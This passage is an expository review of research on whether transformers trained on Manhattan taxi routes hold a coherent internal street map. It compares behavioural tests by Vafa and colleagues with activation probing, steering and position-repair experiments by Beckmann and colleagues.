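Each intersection on the map can have at most one exit in each direction. In the main version, an intersection can have at most four exits in total, and no street can join intersections more than half a mile apart. If the limit on exits leaves no room for a street, or the ride ends somewhere other than its destination, the algorithm abandons that ride. The procedure favours the model, because it uses a real street whenever it can and adds no false ones for a legal ride.

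Even so, the random-walk model's map was covered in false streets. Some had impossible orientations, such as a street labelled north-west that heads east, and others would have to be flyovers crossing several blocks. Looser limits of eight exits and one mile also gave incoherent maps.

These random pairs are unlike the training data, and the rides between them are harder. The share of valid rides fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with 50,000 rides between pairs chosen as in training. More than 95% of those rides were valid, but the maps still contained false streets.

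About 20% of the random-walk model's 6,400 rides were invalid. An independent error rate of just 0.3% per turn would produce the same share of invalid rides if each ride had 70 turns. A model that is right on almost every turn could therefore still yield a messy map, and the obvious objection is that the model has the correct map and occasionally outputs a wrong turn.

The researchers built a control to test whether isolated errors could explain the false streets. They took valid rides, chose 20% of them at random, and replaced one direction in each of those with a random one, so that the set had the same share of invalid rides as the model's output. The algorithm drew a much cleaner map from this set than from the model's output, so isolated errors of this kind cannot account for the false streets.

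However, the control covers only one kind of error. When the researchers relabelled a single turn, the rest of the ride still followed on from the taxi's real next intersection, so the algorithm could account for the change by adding one short street to that intersection. Suppose instead that a model has a perfect map but loses track of the taxi, and continues as if it were several blocks away. The ride then contains an illegal turn followed by a run of turns that fit the wrong part of the city. The algorithm looks for the place where that run fits best and draws a long false street to it, so the picture would show a flyover that isn't in the model's map.

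The algorithm can also make the map look worse as it runs, because each invented street stays in place and takes up one of the four exits. It failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 random-walk rides (31%), although only about 20% were invalid, so some valid rides must have failed because of false streets left by earlier rides.

### Forced detours

The last test interrupts the models while they are driving. A model generates a ride as usual, but with some fixed probability at each turn, the researchers replace its choice with another legal one. In the random version, they pick any legal move. In the adversarial version, they pick the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. They make sure that the taxi can always still reach its destination within the 100-move limit. The table gives the percentage of rides that remained valid:

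| | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random:** shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| **Adversarial:** shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides of that length would include at least one forced turn. The shortest-path model failed on close to that share of rides in the adversarial version, so a single unexpected turn was evidently enough to ruin most of the rides in which one occurred.

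The random-walk model, by contrast, was still right in 97% of rides when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random ones, and in 93% when they used the least likely moves instead. Its accuracy dropped sharply only when they replaced 75% of its turns. The standard errors at that level, 4 and 5 points, are small compared with the drop.

In the published experiment, the researchers override 1% of the moves but close no streets, so the model can use the same street again later in the ride. Popular accounts describe the test as closing streets. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 67% after 1% of the streets are closed. The 67% figure applies only to the shortest-path model, and the random-walk model lost almost nothing at the same detour rate. Quanta Magazine's *'World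 Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* also describes the researchers as blocking 1% of streets at random, and presents the result as evidence that language models learn "bags of heuristics" in place of a world model.

Vafa and colleagues attribute the detour failures to incoherent world models, and point out that the random-walk model does best on both kinds of test. This agreement is good evidence that compression and distinction predict something of practical value, but weaker evidence about what causes the failures. A model trained only on shortest paths has never had to continue from a wasted move, as a detour requires, whereas the random-walk model trained on rides full of wasted moves. The shortest-paths model could therefore fail because it lacks a map of the streets, or because it has never learned to use its map after a wrong turn.

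*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) is one of the later papers that use the taxi data to compare training methods. Some later tests are less demanding than others. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) measures robustness with forced turns at a rate of only 1%, and the original random-walk model already scored 99% or more at that rate.

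### Wrong routes and wrong maps

These experiments are convincing as tests of outputs. None of the three models accepts the same continuations as the real street map, and two of them fail after a single unexpected turn. These failures matter to anyone who hopes to infer the structure of a city or a protein from the sequences a model generates.

MIT goes further and reports that the models had not formed an accurate internal map. That is a claim about activations and weights, and only the position probe tested those. The disagreement is partly over definitions. By the standard of Vafa and colleagues, a program that looked up every legal continuation in a table would have recovered the world model, because only its outputs count. Li and colleagues explicitly reject this in their 2025 paper on the meaning of "world model". They argue that even if a lookup table could predict every position in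 tic-tac-toe, it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Their definition requires an internal representation of the state of the world, even when predictions are perfectly accurate.

Behavioural tests also can't identify why a model makes an illegal turn. Its stored map could contain a false street, or the map could be correct but the model could have misjudged the taxi's position. The map and position could also both be correct but be overridden by another influence on the output, such as a tendency to head towards the destination. Any of these would lower the compression score, put false streets on the reconstructed map and worsen performance on rides with detours.

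The study's one internal measurement is hard to reconcile with a badly wrong map. A probe recovered the taxi's position from the random-walk model 99% of the time, and it is difficult to see how the model could track a taxi so well without some knowledge of where the streets lead. Vafa and colleagues conclude instead that the probe is too weak a test to reveal the map's incoherence. Both readings are possible, partly because the probe used rides from the ordinary test data, while the compression test chose its intersections and destinations at random, which can put them much further apart than in most random walks.

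It is possible to ask the compression question about a network's internals. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does so for transformers that track a changing state and write out each intermediate step. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sets of neurons that are active after two sequences leading to the same state, its compression score is the overlap between them:

compression = |*N*₁ ∩ *N*₂| / |*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂|

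For sequences that lead to different states, distinction is one minus the overlap. As with probes, a high score would not show that later layers use what the neurons encode.

Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model. They argue that its map is accurate and that its illegal turns come mainly from losing track of the taxi's position.

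## The street map and goal direction found inside the random-walk taxi model

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT, for the street map that Vafa and colleagues had judged incoherent. They also looked for the model's estimates of the taxi's position and the direction to its goal. The model has 48 layers, and its residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token.

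### One feature for each intersection

Taxis pass the same intersection on many rides, with different origins, destinations and routes. To find the feature for an intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to it and subtracted the average over all intersections:

*u*(*v*) = *c*(*v*) − *c*(all)

Here *c*(*v*) is the mean activation at intersection *v*, *c*(all) is the overall mean, and *u*(*v*) is the feature. Averaging cancels most of what differs between rides, so this difference of means mainly contains what visits to *v* have in common.

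To read the taxi's position on a new ride, the researchers found the intersection whose mean activation was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this gave the right intersection in 99.7% of about 202,000 states from 4,000 rides, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. To check for badly represented neighbourhoods, they also scored each intersection separately on another 6,000 rides. Of the 4,497 intersections that came up, 99.6% were decoded correctly at least 90% of the time, and the worst 77.8% of the time.

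The trained probe in the original study also reached 99% accuracy, so the simplicity of this readout is more informative than its accuracy. In the Karel experiments, a capable probe could have executed the commands itself. Here, the readout only compares an activation with a list of averages, which is far too simple a method to follow 30 turns through an irregular street network, and the text never gives the taxi's position after the first token. The model must therefore have done most of the computation needed to find that position.

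### Teleporting the taxi

The next test was whether changing the encoded position changes the taxi's next move. Each test scene has a goal *D* and two intersections, *X* and *T*, that are both one move from it but in different directions. Suppose *X* is just west of the goal and *T* is just south of it:

1. The prompt gives an origin, the goal *D* and a single move that takes the taxi to *X*. The correct next move is east.
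2. At layer 11, the researchers subtract 1.5 times the feature for *X* from the activation at that move and add 1.5 times the feature for *T*.
3. The remaining layers run normally, and the researchers take the highest-scoring option among the eight directions and the token that ends the ride.
4. The edit succeeds if the model now chooses north, the move that leads from *T* to *D*.

The edit succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes. Without an edit the rate was 0%, which only confirms that the model wasn't already choosing the move for *T*. The more important control added the features of random intersections, and it succeeded in 8.0% of scenes. A disturbance of this kind therefore isn't enough to produce the right move, which the maze edits hadn't shown.

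The researchers then tested the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes, which covered 4,202 intersections. On average, it raised the probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%. The edit succeeded at least once for 99.3% of intersections. This criterion is lenient because, with about six scenes per intersection, an edit with an 8% success rate would succeed at least once for roughly 39% of intersections if the scenes were independent. The edit also worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of intersections, which is more convincing evidence.

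Directions from trained probes worked much less well, succeeding at most 59.0% of the time across the layers tested. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why this can happen. Suppose the direction for one fact partly overlaps with the direction for an unrelated fact that also varies in the data. A classifier can separate its examples better by tilting away from the unrelated direction, but its direction then no longer matches that of the fact it was trained to detect. The difference between the two averages doesn't tilt, because the unrelated variation cancels out.

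Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes in three general language models. Each direction is proportional to

(*S* + *λI*)⁻¹ · (difference of means)

where *S* records how much the activations vary within each class, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* controls how far the formula ignores that variation. A small *λ* gives a direction suited to classification, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for changing the model's behaviour was at or closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. This agrees with the experiments on birth years by Emneby and colleagues, where penalising large weights made probe directions more effective for editing.

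The same trade-off appeared in the taxi model trained on shortest paths. A probe decoded the taxi's position better than the difference of means did (92.3% versus 53.9%), but it teleported the taxi less often (20.5% versus 35.5%).

The teleportation test shows that the model uses its encoded position, but not that it represents where each street leads. When the taxi is one block south of its goal, the model could choose correctly using only the goal's direction and the fact that north is a legal move, so testing for streets required other experiments.

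### The exits from each intersection

The simplest knowledge of streets is which moves are legal at each intersection. The researchers tested for it with the logit lens, a simpler version of the tuned lens that applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation without a translator. They applied it to the average activation for each intersection at layer 31 and counted a move as legal if its probability exceeded 1%. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common set.

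This result adds little to what the model's behaviour already shows. In a random walk, every available street has a good chance of coming next, so a good predictor will on average give each legal move a substantial probability. By layer 31, the activations may already contain much of that prediction. A more informative result comes from layer 18, where a linear probe trained on 80% of the intersections predicted the legal moves at the other 20% with an F1 score of 0.989. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it scores each move separately rather than the complete set of legal moves at an intersection.

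### Where the streets lead

Beckmann and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model represents which intersection a taxi will reach by going east, not just whether the taxi can go east.

The steering test starts with a four-token prompt made up of an origin, a destination, a slot for the taxi's position and a move. The researchers replaced the activations at the first three tokens with averages from other rides, so that the prompt described no particular journey. They then added the feature for one intersection at the position slot in layers 1 to 18, fed in a legal move and let the model process it normally. They ranked all 4,516 intersection features by how much each grew at the move token as they strengthened the added feature.

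On the toy map, the only exit from junction A leads east to junction C, so adding the feature for A and feeding in "east" should make the feature for C grow most. Across 8,934 of Manhattan's 9,846 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first in 76.6% of cases and in the top five in 93.3%. A random ranking would put it first about once in 4,500 attempts.

This test largely avoids the problem with the Karel probes. The researchers never trained a classifier on the street connections, so the step from one intersection to the next had to come from the model. The setup is artificial, though, because the model receives a single, strongly amplified past position without the rest of an ordinary ride. The researchers treat success as sufficient evidence that the model encodes a street, but they do not treat failure as proof that it does not. Smaller models trained on the same walks did much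 worse on the steering test, even though other evidence showed that they encode the streets well.

The probing test used ordinary rides instead. The researchers trained eight linear probes, one for each direction, to predict the feature of the intersection a move would lead to from the current activation. They took the closest of the 4,516 features to the probe's output as its answer. A quarter of the intersections never served as starting points in training, so the probes could not memorise the streets leaving them. At layer 15, the probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from those intersections, including moves the taxi didn't take. When the researchers shuffled the training answers, accuracy fell to 0.03%.

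The probes could have relied partly on geographic coordinates. A linear readout of the intersection features predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an *R*² of 0.988, meaning it explained 98.8% of the variation. An untrained network reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, perhaps because rides through neighbouring intersections often share origins and so produce similar averages even with random weights. If the features contain coordinates, a probe for "north" might find the next intersection by moving the estimated position slightly northward, even if they contain no record of the street.

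The coordinate readout looks too coarse for that. An *R*² of 0.988 corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the standard deviation, which on an island about 20 kilometres long is roughly half a kilometre, or several short blocks. The probing test is therefore weaker evidence of stored streets than the steering test, although the features might contain finer local geometry in some other form. Together, the two tests make it very unlikely that the street map is badly wrong.

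Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model satisfies two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing a world, namely that its internal structure matches the city's and that it uses this structure to act. Their evidence for the second condition is the teleportation test. They make no such claim for the coordinates, which they only decoded.

### Keeping track of the taxi

A model with a correct map still has to compute the taxi's position. It could retrace the whole ride from the origin at every turn, or update an earlier estimate of the position. Updating takes fewer steps but depends on the earlier estimate being available and correct.

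To find out which method the model uses, the researchers erased the position information at the earlier moves in rides of 27 to 34 moves. They identified the part of the activation space that contains most of the variation between intersection features, then replaced that part at each earlier move with its average for moves in the same direction. They recomputed what the attention heads could read from those moves and reran the model only for the final token. They left the origin, the destination, the final move and the rest of each activation unchanged.

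| Earlier positions left intact | Current intersection decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Last 20 | 99.2% |
| Last 6 | 91.7% |
| Last 1 | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Erasing an equally large random part of the activations left accuracy at 99.8%, and removing the features for the past moves left it at 99.0%. The model therefore relies mainly on its recent position estimates rather than on the original list of turns.

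The model uses several earlier estimates of the taxi's position, not just the latest. When only the most recent estimate was kept, the model gave the right answer in three-fifths of cases, even though that estimate and the final move should in principle determine the new position. Using several estimates probably compensates for errors in any one of them, since each limits where the taxi can be now.

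The model also seems to have another method for short rides, where it is evidently easier to trace the few turns directly from the known origin. With all the earlier positions erased, it still found the right intersection 69.2% of the time after 2 to 4 moves, compared with 14.2% after 43 to 60.

These results concern the decoded position, not the taxi's next move. The teleportation test shows that the next move depends on the encoded position.

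A smaller experiment found a similar change from moves to positions. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter transformer on random walks over four-by-four grids. The text names every square the walk visits, but the names change between sequences, so the model has to work out each layout from its prompt. The researchers had it complete loops of 4 to 12 moves while they zeroed the activations at all past direction words from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy was close to zero when they started in the early layers, but 100% when they started at layer 8 or later. By then the model no longer needed the direction words, and a linear probe could recover the squares' coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.93.

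### A compass for the goal

At most intersections, the model must choose between two or more legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that it also encodes the straight-line direction from the taxi to its goal, which they call the goal compass. Exploratory work with a sparse autoencoder had revealed features that responded to this direction, and the researchers then extracted the direction using differences of means.

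A direction needs two dimensions because it is circular. On a single line from 0° to 360°, 1° and 359° would be near opposite ends, although they are almost the same direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that general language models similarly represent days of the week and months as circles, and use these circles for calendar arithmetic.

To construct the compass, the researchers first subtracted the average activation for the taxi's current intersection, so that the result would reflect the goal's direction more than the taxi's location. They divided the states from 6,000 rides into 16 groups by direction to the goal, each covering 22.5°, and averaged the activations in each group. They combined these averages into two axes:

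*v*(cos) = Σ cos(*θ*) · *m*(*θ*)

*v*(sin) = Σ sin(*θ*) · *m*(*θ*)

The sums run over the 16 groups, where *θ* is the direction at the centre of a group and *m*(*θ*) is the group's average activation. A group centred at 0° contributes only to the first axis, and one centred at 90° only to the second. The components of a new activation along the two axes form an angle, which is the direction it encodes.

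On held-out rides, the median error at layer 16 was 18.1°, compared with 90° for guessing. The model's eight possible moves are 45° apart, so an estimate off by 18.1° would usually still point to the move nearest the true direction.

The compass affects where the taxi goes. At each turn, the researchers replaced the model's compass reading with a chosen direction and took the model's highest-scoring legal move, for up to 12 moves. The direction from the start to the end of the route differed from the chosen direction by a median of 18.1°, coincidentally the same as the decoding error. The best available routes would have had a median error of 1.0°, so the streets were not the main limit. The edit worked for all 16 directions tested, and worked best for those near Manhattan's long axis.

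### Legal streets without a destination

To test whether the model depends on the compass, the researchers erased the two compass dimensions at layer 18 and let the model generate rides of up to 128 moves. A ride counted as successful if it visited the goal at any point. As a control, they erased two random dimensions instead.

| Moves from origin to goal | Compass intact | Compass removed | Random dimensions removed |
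|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, between 99.5% and 99.7% of moves remained legal. The taxi still followed real streets but often missed its destination, especially a distant one. Some of the remaining successes must be luck, since a taxi that wanders for 128 moves will often pass a goal only a few blocks away. The results don't include a taxi that turns at random for comparison, so they don't show how much of the remaining 23% comes from luck rather than other information about the goal.

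The model's scores for each move, called logits, show why its moves stay legal when the compass is changed. The difference between two moves' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. At layer 32, intersection features alone gave legal moves logits of around +12 and illegal ones around −4, a gap of 16 that corresponds to odds of almost nine million to one. The same features hardly distinguished legal moves towards the goal from those away from it, with a difference of 0.11. Turning the compass from away from the goal to towards it changed that difference by 1.94, which multiplies the odds by about seven. The researchers measured the two effects in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but the compass is clearly strong enough to choose between legal moves and far too weak to make an illegal one likely.

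A legality rate of 99.5% overstates how complete the separation is over whole rides. If errors were independent, a taxi making 100 moves at that rate would have a 39% chance of at least one illegal turn, so illegal turns may account for some of the missed goals. Testing single moves avoids this problem. Removing the compass changed which legal move the model ranked highest in 33.0% of 2,500 prompts, compared with 0.2% for random dimensions, and the top-ranked move remained legal. The move could not have changed at every intersection, since some have only one exit.

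This model's knowledge of the streets is therefore at least partly separate from its pursuit of a goal. We can't conclude from a missed destination alone that its map is false, or from a legal ride that it is heading for its destination. The compass is also simpler than a route planner because it gives only the straight-line direction. That is usually a good guide to the next move in a grid of streets, but not where a river or a dead end blocks the way.

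### Arriving and wandering

The model also has to detect when the ride is over. To find the feature that represents this, the researchers took 1,500 moments from training rides and made two versions of each, one with the taxi's current intersection as the destination and one with an intersection at least 15 moves away. The route was the same in both versions, so any difference in the activations had to come from whether the taxi had arrived.

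A difference-of-means direction at layer 20 distinguished the two versions perfectly on the held-out half of the pairs. When the researchers added this direction to the model's activations while the taxi was far from its goal, the token that ends the ride became the most probable in 98.3% of cases. The edit was as large as the activation itself, but a random direction of the same size never had this effect.

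This feature responds to arrival, not to stopping in general. In difficult rides generated by the model, it was active at 93% of correct stops but at 13% of endings where the model had stopped in the wrong place or run out of moves. The average probability of the end token was at least 0.80 in both groups, so something other than the arrival feature must also be able to make the model stop.

Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders on the way. Random walks often pass through their eventual destination and continue, so the model has to distinguish these early passes from final arrivals. The researchers averaged the layer 16 activations for each case in the training rides, and the difference between the two averages classified held-out examples with 83.6% accuracy.

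They then edited this direction at every move on routes between places 10 to 25 moves apart:

| Edit | Average length, relative to the shortest path | Rides ending at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 times | 94.7% |
| Towards commitment to the goal | 1.26 times | 88.6% |
| Towards wandering | 4.64 times | 41.7% |

The lengths include only the rides that ended at the goal. Even so, a model trained on random walks takes fairly direct routes after one adjustment, so its usual detours must come mostly from imitating those walks and not from an inability to find shorter routes.

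Beckmann and colleagues call this the commit-to-goal feature, though it might partly represent how much of the ride has passed. The early visits to the goal all came from the first 40% of their rides, and the final visits came at the end. The feature also moves towards commitment late in the model's own rides. Training rides had fewer than 100 moves, so representing that the end is near could lead the model to favour a direct route.

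### How the features share space

The taxi model has 4,516 intersection features but only 1,600 dimensions, so it has to store them in superposition. It packs them much more tightly than this requires, with 90% of their variance at layer 18 lying in 244 dimensions.

The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°. At that angle, an activation with a strength of 1 along one feature has a strength of about 0.67 along the other. The correct intersection still has the highest value, but by a smaller margin than if the features were perpendicular, which leaves less room for noise.

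The arrangement of the features follows each intersection's exits more closely than its location. The researchers grouped the intersections by their exact set of legal moves, which gave 104 groups, and averaged the features in each group. For 91.4% of intersections, the feature was closest to its own group's average. This figure is somewhat inflated, especially for small groups, because each average includes the feature being tested. Comparing individual features avoids that problem. For 61.0% of intersections, the nearest other feature belonged to an intersection with exactly the same legal moves. The most common set of moves covers 9.6% of intersections, so two random intersections would share a set less than a tenth of the time.

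Geography still has some influence. Among pairs with the same legal moves, the closest fifth on the map had an average cosine similarity of 0.290, compared with 0.213 for the farthest fifth. But when the researchers clustered the features algorithmically, the clusters agreed much better with the sets of legal moves than with areas of the map (0.574 against 0.192, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

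Baumgartner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the last two layers of their small random-walk model. Corner squares formed four separate clusters, edge squares grouped together if they allowed the same moves, and middle squares, which allow every move, formed a single cluster.

In a 2025 study of fine-tuned models, Vafa and colleagues interpreted this kind of grouping as a sign that a model has learned only what it needs to predict the next token. When they fine-tuned an Othello model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

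In the taxi model, such grouping exists alongside a more detailed representation. Junctions with the same exits have similar features, but the features are distinct enough for the researchers to decode nearly every junction and teleport the taxi to a particular one. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the grouping helps, because if the model confuses two junctions with the same exits, its next move will still be legal.

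## Why behavioural and internal tests disagree about the taxi model

The random-walk taxi model fails the output tests of Vafa and colleagues, yet Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map in its activations. Most of their internal measurements came from rides like those in training, whereas the output tests often involve much longer journeys. Beckmann and colleagues argue that on these journeys the model still has its map but no longer tracks the taxi's position correctly.

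### Long rides far from the goal

Vafa and colleagues chose origins and destinations at random from the whole city when they drew the street map implied by the model's routes. Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 new rides between similar pairs and call this set the stress test. In Vafa and colleagues' set, the destination is a median of 32 moves from the origin, compared with 9 in ordinary rides. The model also takes indirect routes, like the rides it was trained on, and it never learned position codes for rides of more than about 100 moves. It can therefore nearly run out of moves while still far from the destination.

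The taxi model reached its goal in 81% of stress-test rides and made an illegal move in 8.5%. In roughly another 10%, it stayed on real streets but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. The 20% of rides that were invalid in the 2024 study include both kinds of failure, but only an illegal move can directly add a false street to the map.

Most of the illegal moves came late in the ride and far from the goal. States with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 still to go made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the stress test, but 57.4% of the rides that left the street map did so in these states. By these figures, the model was about 24 times as likely to make an illegal move in such a state as in any other. The other 42.6% of failures happened in less extreme states, so a long ride and a distant goal together are only part of the explanation.

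### How the wrong intersection takes over

The researchers measured how strongly the model encodes the taxi's true intersection at layer 18. If *v* is the activation minus its overall average, and *û*(*T*) is the true intersection's feature scaled to length 1, then

position signal = *v* · *û*(*T*)

Noise is the typical strength of *v* along a fixed sample of 96 intersection features. Because the features overlap, a strong signal for the true intersection also activates its neighbours in activation space. It follows from the definition that a wrong intersection *n* scores higher than the true one when

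*r* · *û*(*n*) > position signal × (1 − cos *θ*)

Here *r* is what remains of *v* after removing the true signal, and *θ* is the angle between the two features. At the average nearest-neighbour angle of 48.1°, the right side is about a third of the signal. For the neighbour to take over, stray activity must reach about 170 units when the signal is 509, the level the researchers restore in their repairs, but only 57 when the signal is 171.

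Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakens with distance from the goal, on improbable routes, and at intersections whose features overlap with those of many others. It usually gets stronger as the ride goes on, but drops sharply when the ride is long and the goal is still distant. Noise grows with the number of moves. In 800 partial rides, they changed only the destination, from at most 5 moves away to at least 30. This weakened the signal in 86.5% of cases, although the taxi had not moved. They don't know why this happens, and changing the destination also changes how probable the route is.

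The researchers then weakened the signal and added noise in 700 stress rides where the model had the right intersection and preferred a legal move. This caused the model to start choosing illegal moves. They also linked the errors to particular intersections by pushing the activation, in 400 states, towards one wrong intersection whose feature was already partly active. At three increasing strengths, the model's preferred move became illegal in 18%, 42% and 48% of cases, and every one of those moves would have been legal at that wrong intersection. Pushing in a random direction produced illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

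### Four kinds of failure

Most position errors do no harm. In the stress test, the strongest feature was for the wrong intersection at 1.5% of steps, and in 68% of these cases the model returned to the right one within five moves. In these recoveries, the wrong feature is usually close to the right one (median cosine similarity 0.65), and the two intersections usually allow the same moves, so the next move is legal and the model can use its earlier position estimates to correct itself.

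Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves into four main types. They tried to repair each type at layer 18 by removing the noise from the part of the activation that encodes position, leaving only the true intersection's share.

| Type | Strongest intersection feature | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | wrong, but overlaps with the true one | 24.7% | 80% |
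| Silent slip | right, but wrong ones are also active | 23.9% | 90% |
| Full corruption | wrong and almost unrelated to the true one | 28.7% | 63% |
| Give-up slip | right or wrong, while another feature promotes stopping | 16.2% | 74% |

In a further 6.0% of cases, random sampling of the next token picked an illegal move even though the model gave such moves a total probability below 0.1%. Only 0.5% of cases fitted none of these descriptions.

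The researchers also tried two other repairs, deleting the strongest wrong feature and restoring the true signal. In fatal slips, deleting the feature removed 55% of the illegal probability and restoring the signal removed 56%. In full corruption, deleting the feature removed only 34%, while restoring the signal removed 75%. That makes sense if the position code has broken down generally, because no single wrong feature is then responsible.

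In give-up slips, the stopping feature seems to accompany the illegal moves more than it causes them. Removing it made the model less likely to stop but barely changed the probability of an illegal move. Activations in these states are also unusually large, and reducing the excess lowered the probability of an illegal move by 15 percentage points more than random edits of the same size did.

The four types cover 93.5% of illegal moves, which is less impressive than it looks because the rules are easy to satisfy. When a wrong feature is strongest, any case that isn't already a give-up slip or an unlucky draw counts as a fatal slip or full corruption, depending on the overlap. A silent slip requires only that the illegal move would be legal at one of the 12 or so strongest wrong intersections. The move would be legal at a random intersection 32% of the time, so 12 independent random intersections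 would include a match about 99% of the time. The single strongest wrong feature matched in 55% of silent slips, compared with 32% for a random intersection, which is better evidence of a link.

The repairs are more informative than the categories, although they require researchers to know the taxi's true position. They show that the later layers usually favour legal moves once the position code is right. Supplying the correct position would not help if the model had stored the wrong exits for an intersection.

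A false street in the model's map could still cause errors earlier on. If the model had learned the wrong endpoint for a street, it would lose track of the taxi's position whenever the taxi took that street. But the same streets should then cause errors on short rides too, and on ordinary rides the researchers decoded even the worst intersection correctly 77.8% of the time. The failures are concentrated in long, distant rides, which fits unreliable tracking much better than false streets.

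### Detours and compression again

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the hardest detour test, which forces the least likely legal move at 75% of turns, on 10,000 pairs of intersections. The taxi stopped at its goal in 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move in 25.6% and stopped elsewhere in 10.7%. Individual forced moves weakened the position signal and increased the noise no more than the model's own moves did. But the least likely move usually leads away from the goal, so repeated forcing took the taxi on long, improbable routes to distant places. Full corruption accounted for 49.0% of the illegal moves.

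Vafa and colleagues took failures on the compression test as a sign that the model doesn't recognise when two routes lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. But the activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed.

The failures arose later, during the continuations, about 28% of which left the street map. To test the effect of distance, the researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination:

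| Distance to goal, in moves | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per thousand | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Longer continuations give the model more chances to fail, but distance to the goal must also matter, because the result drops from 0.700 to 0.167 in the last three rows, where the lengths are almost the same. For goals within 11 moves, the model passed the test almost every time. It can therefore treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, at least over distances common in its training data.

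### How much of the 2024 result this explains

If losing track of the taxi causes the failures, supplying its correct position should improve all three test results. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move. The last column below gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that this closed:

| Test | Without the edit | With the edit | Gap closed |
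|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test: rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detours: rides ending at the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit prevented about two-thirds of the stress failures, but most of the shortfall on the other two tests remained. This doesn't refute the explanation, since the edit strengthens the signal at one layer without clearing the noise, and some detour rides fail because the taxi stops in the wrong place. Position errors clearly contribute to the failures on all three tests, but the results don't show how well the model would do if its position code were always right.

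Researchers in the 2024 study had already decoded the taxi's position, but they did not accept this as evidence of a coherent map. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) repeats the concern that probes can mislead and extends the 2024 approach with an output test that needs no probability threshold. The new evidence goes beyond decoding because Beckmann and colleagues also showed where the streets lead in the model's internal map and repaired illegal moves by correcting the position.

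Neither their main text nor their appendices address the control that Vafa and colleagues built, in which 20% of rides contained one wrong turn. The new figures make it more puzzling that this control produced a cleaner map. If the original rides failed in the same proportions as the new ones, only about 8.5% of them contained an illegal move, so the control would have had more than twice as many rides with a wrong turn.

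The number of wrong turns therefore can't explain the tangled map. The map may be tangled because the drawing algorithm adds long false streets after a model loses track of the taxi. To test this, researchers could take valid rides, switch to a wrong intersection partway through, follow real streets from there and draw the resulting map. They could also draw a map from the rides in which the model received the correct position. Beckmann and colleagues report neither experiment, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

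Their account of the failures also covers only one trained network. Vafa and colleagues trained two large models with the same architecture, one on random walks and one on noisy shortest paths. The shortest-paths model did far worse on the output tests, and an accurate map in the random-walks model is no reason to assume that the shortest-paths model has one too.

### One model, three definitions

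Whether the random-walk model has a world model depends partly on the definition. Vafa and colleagues judge a model only by its outputs, and they count rare situations as much as common ones. Their verdict therefore stands even if the model's internal map is perfect and every illegal move comes from an error about where the taxi is.

Beckmann and colleagues take their two conditions, matching structure and use, from the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Iwan Williams. The maze researchers adopted a definition from Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner that also requires use. On the available evidence, the taxi model meets both conditions. But it doesn't use its map reliably enough, and the conditions don't specify how reliable that use must be.

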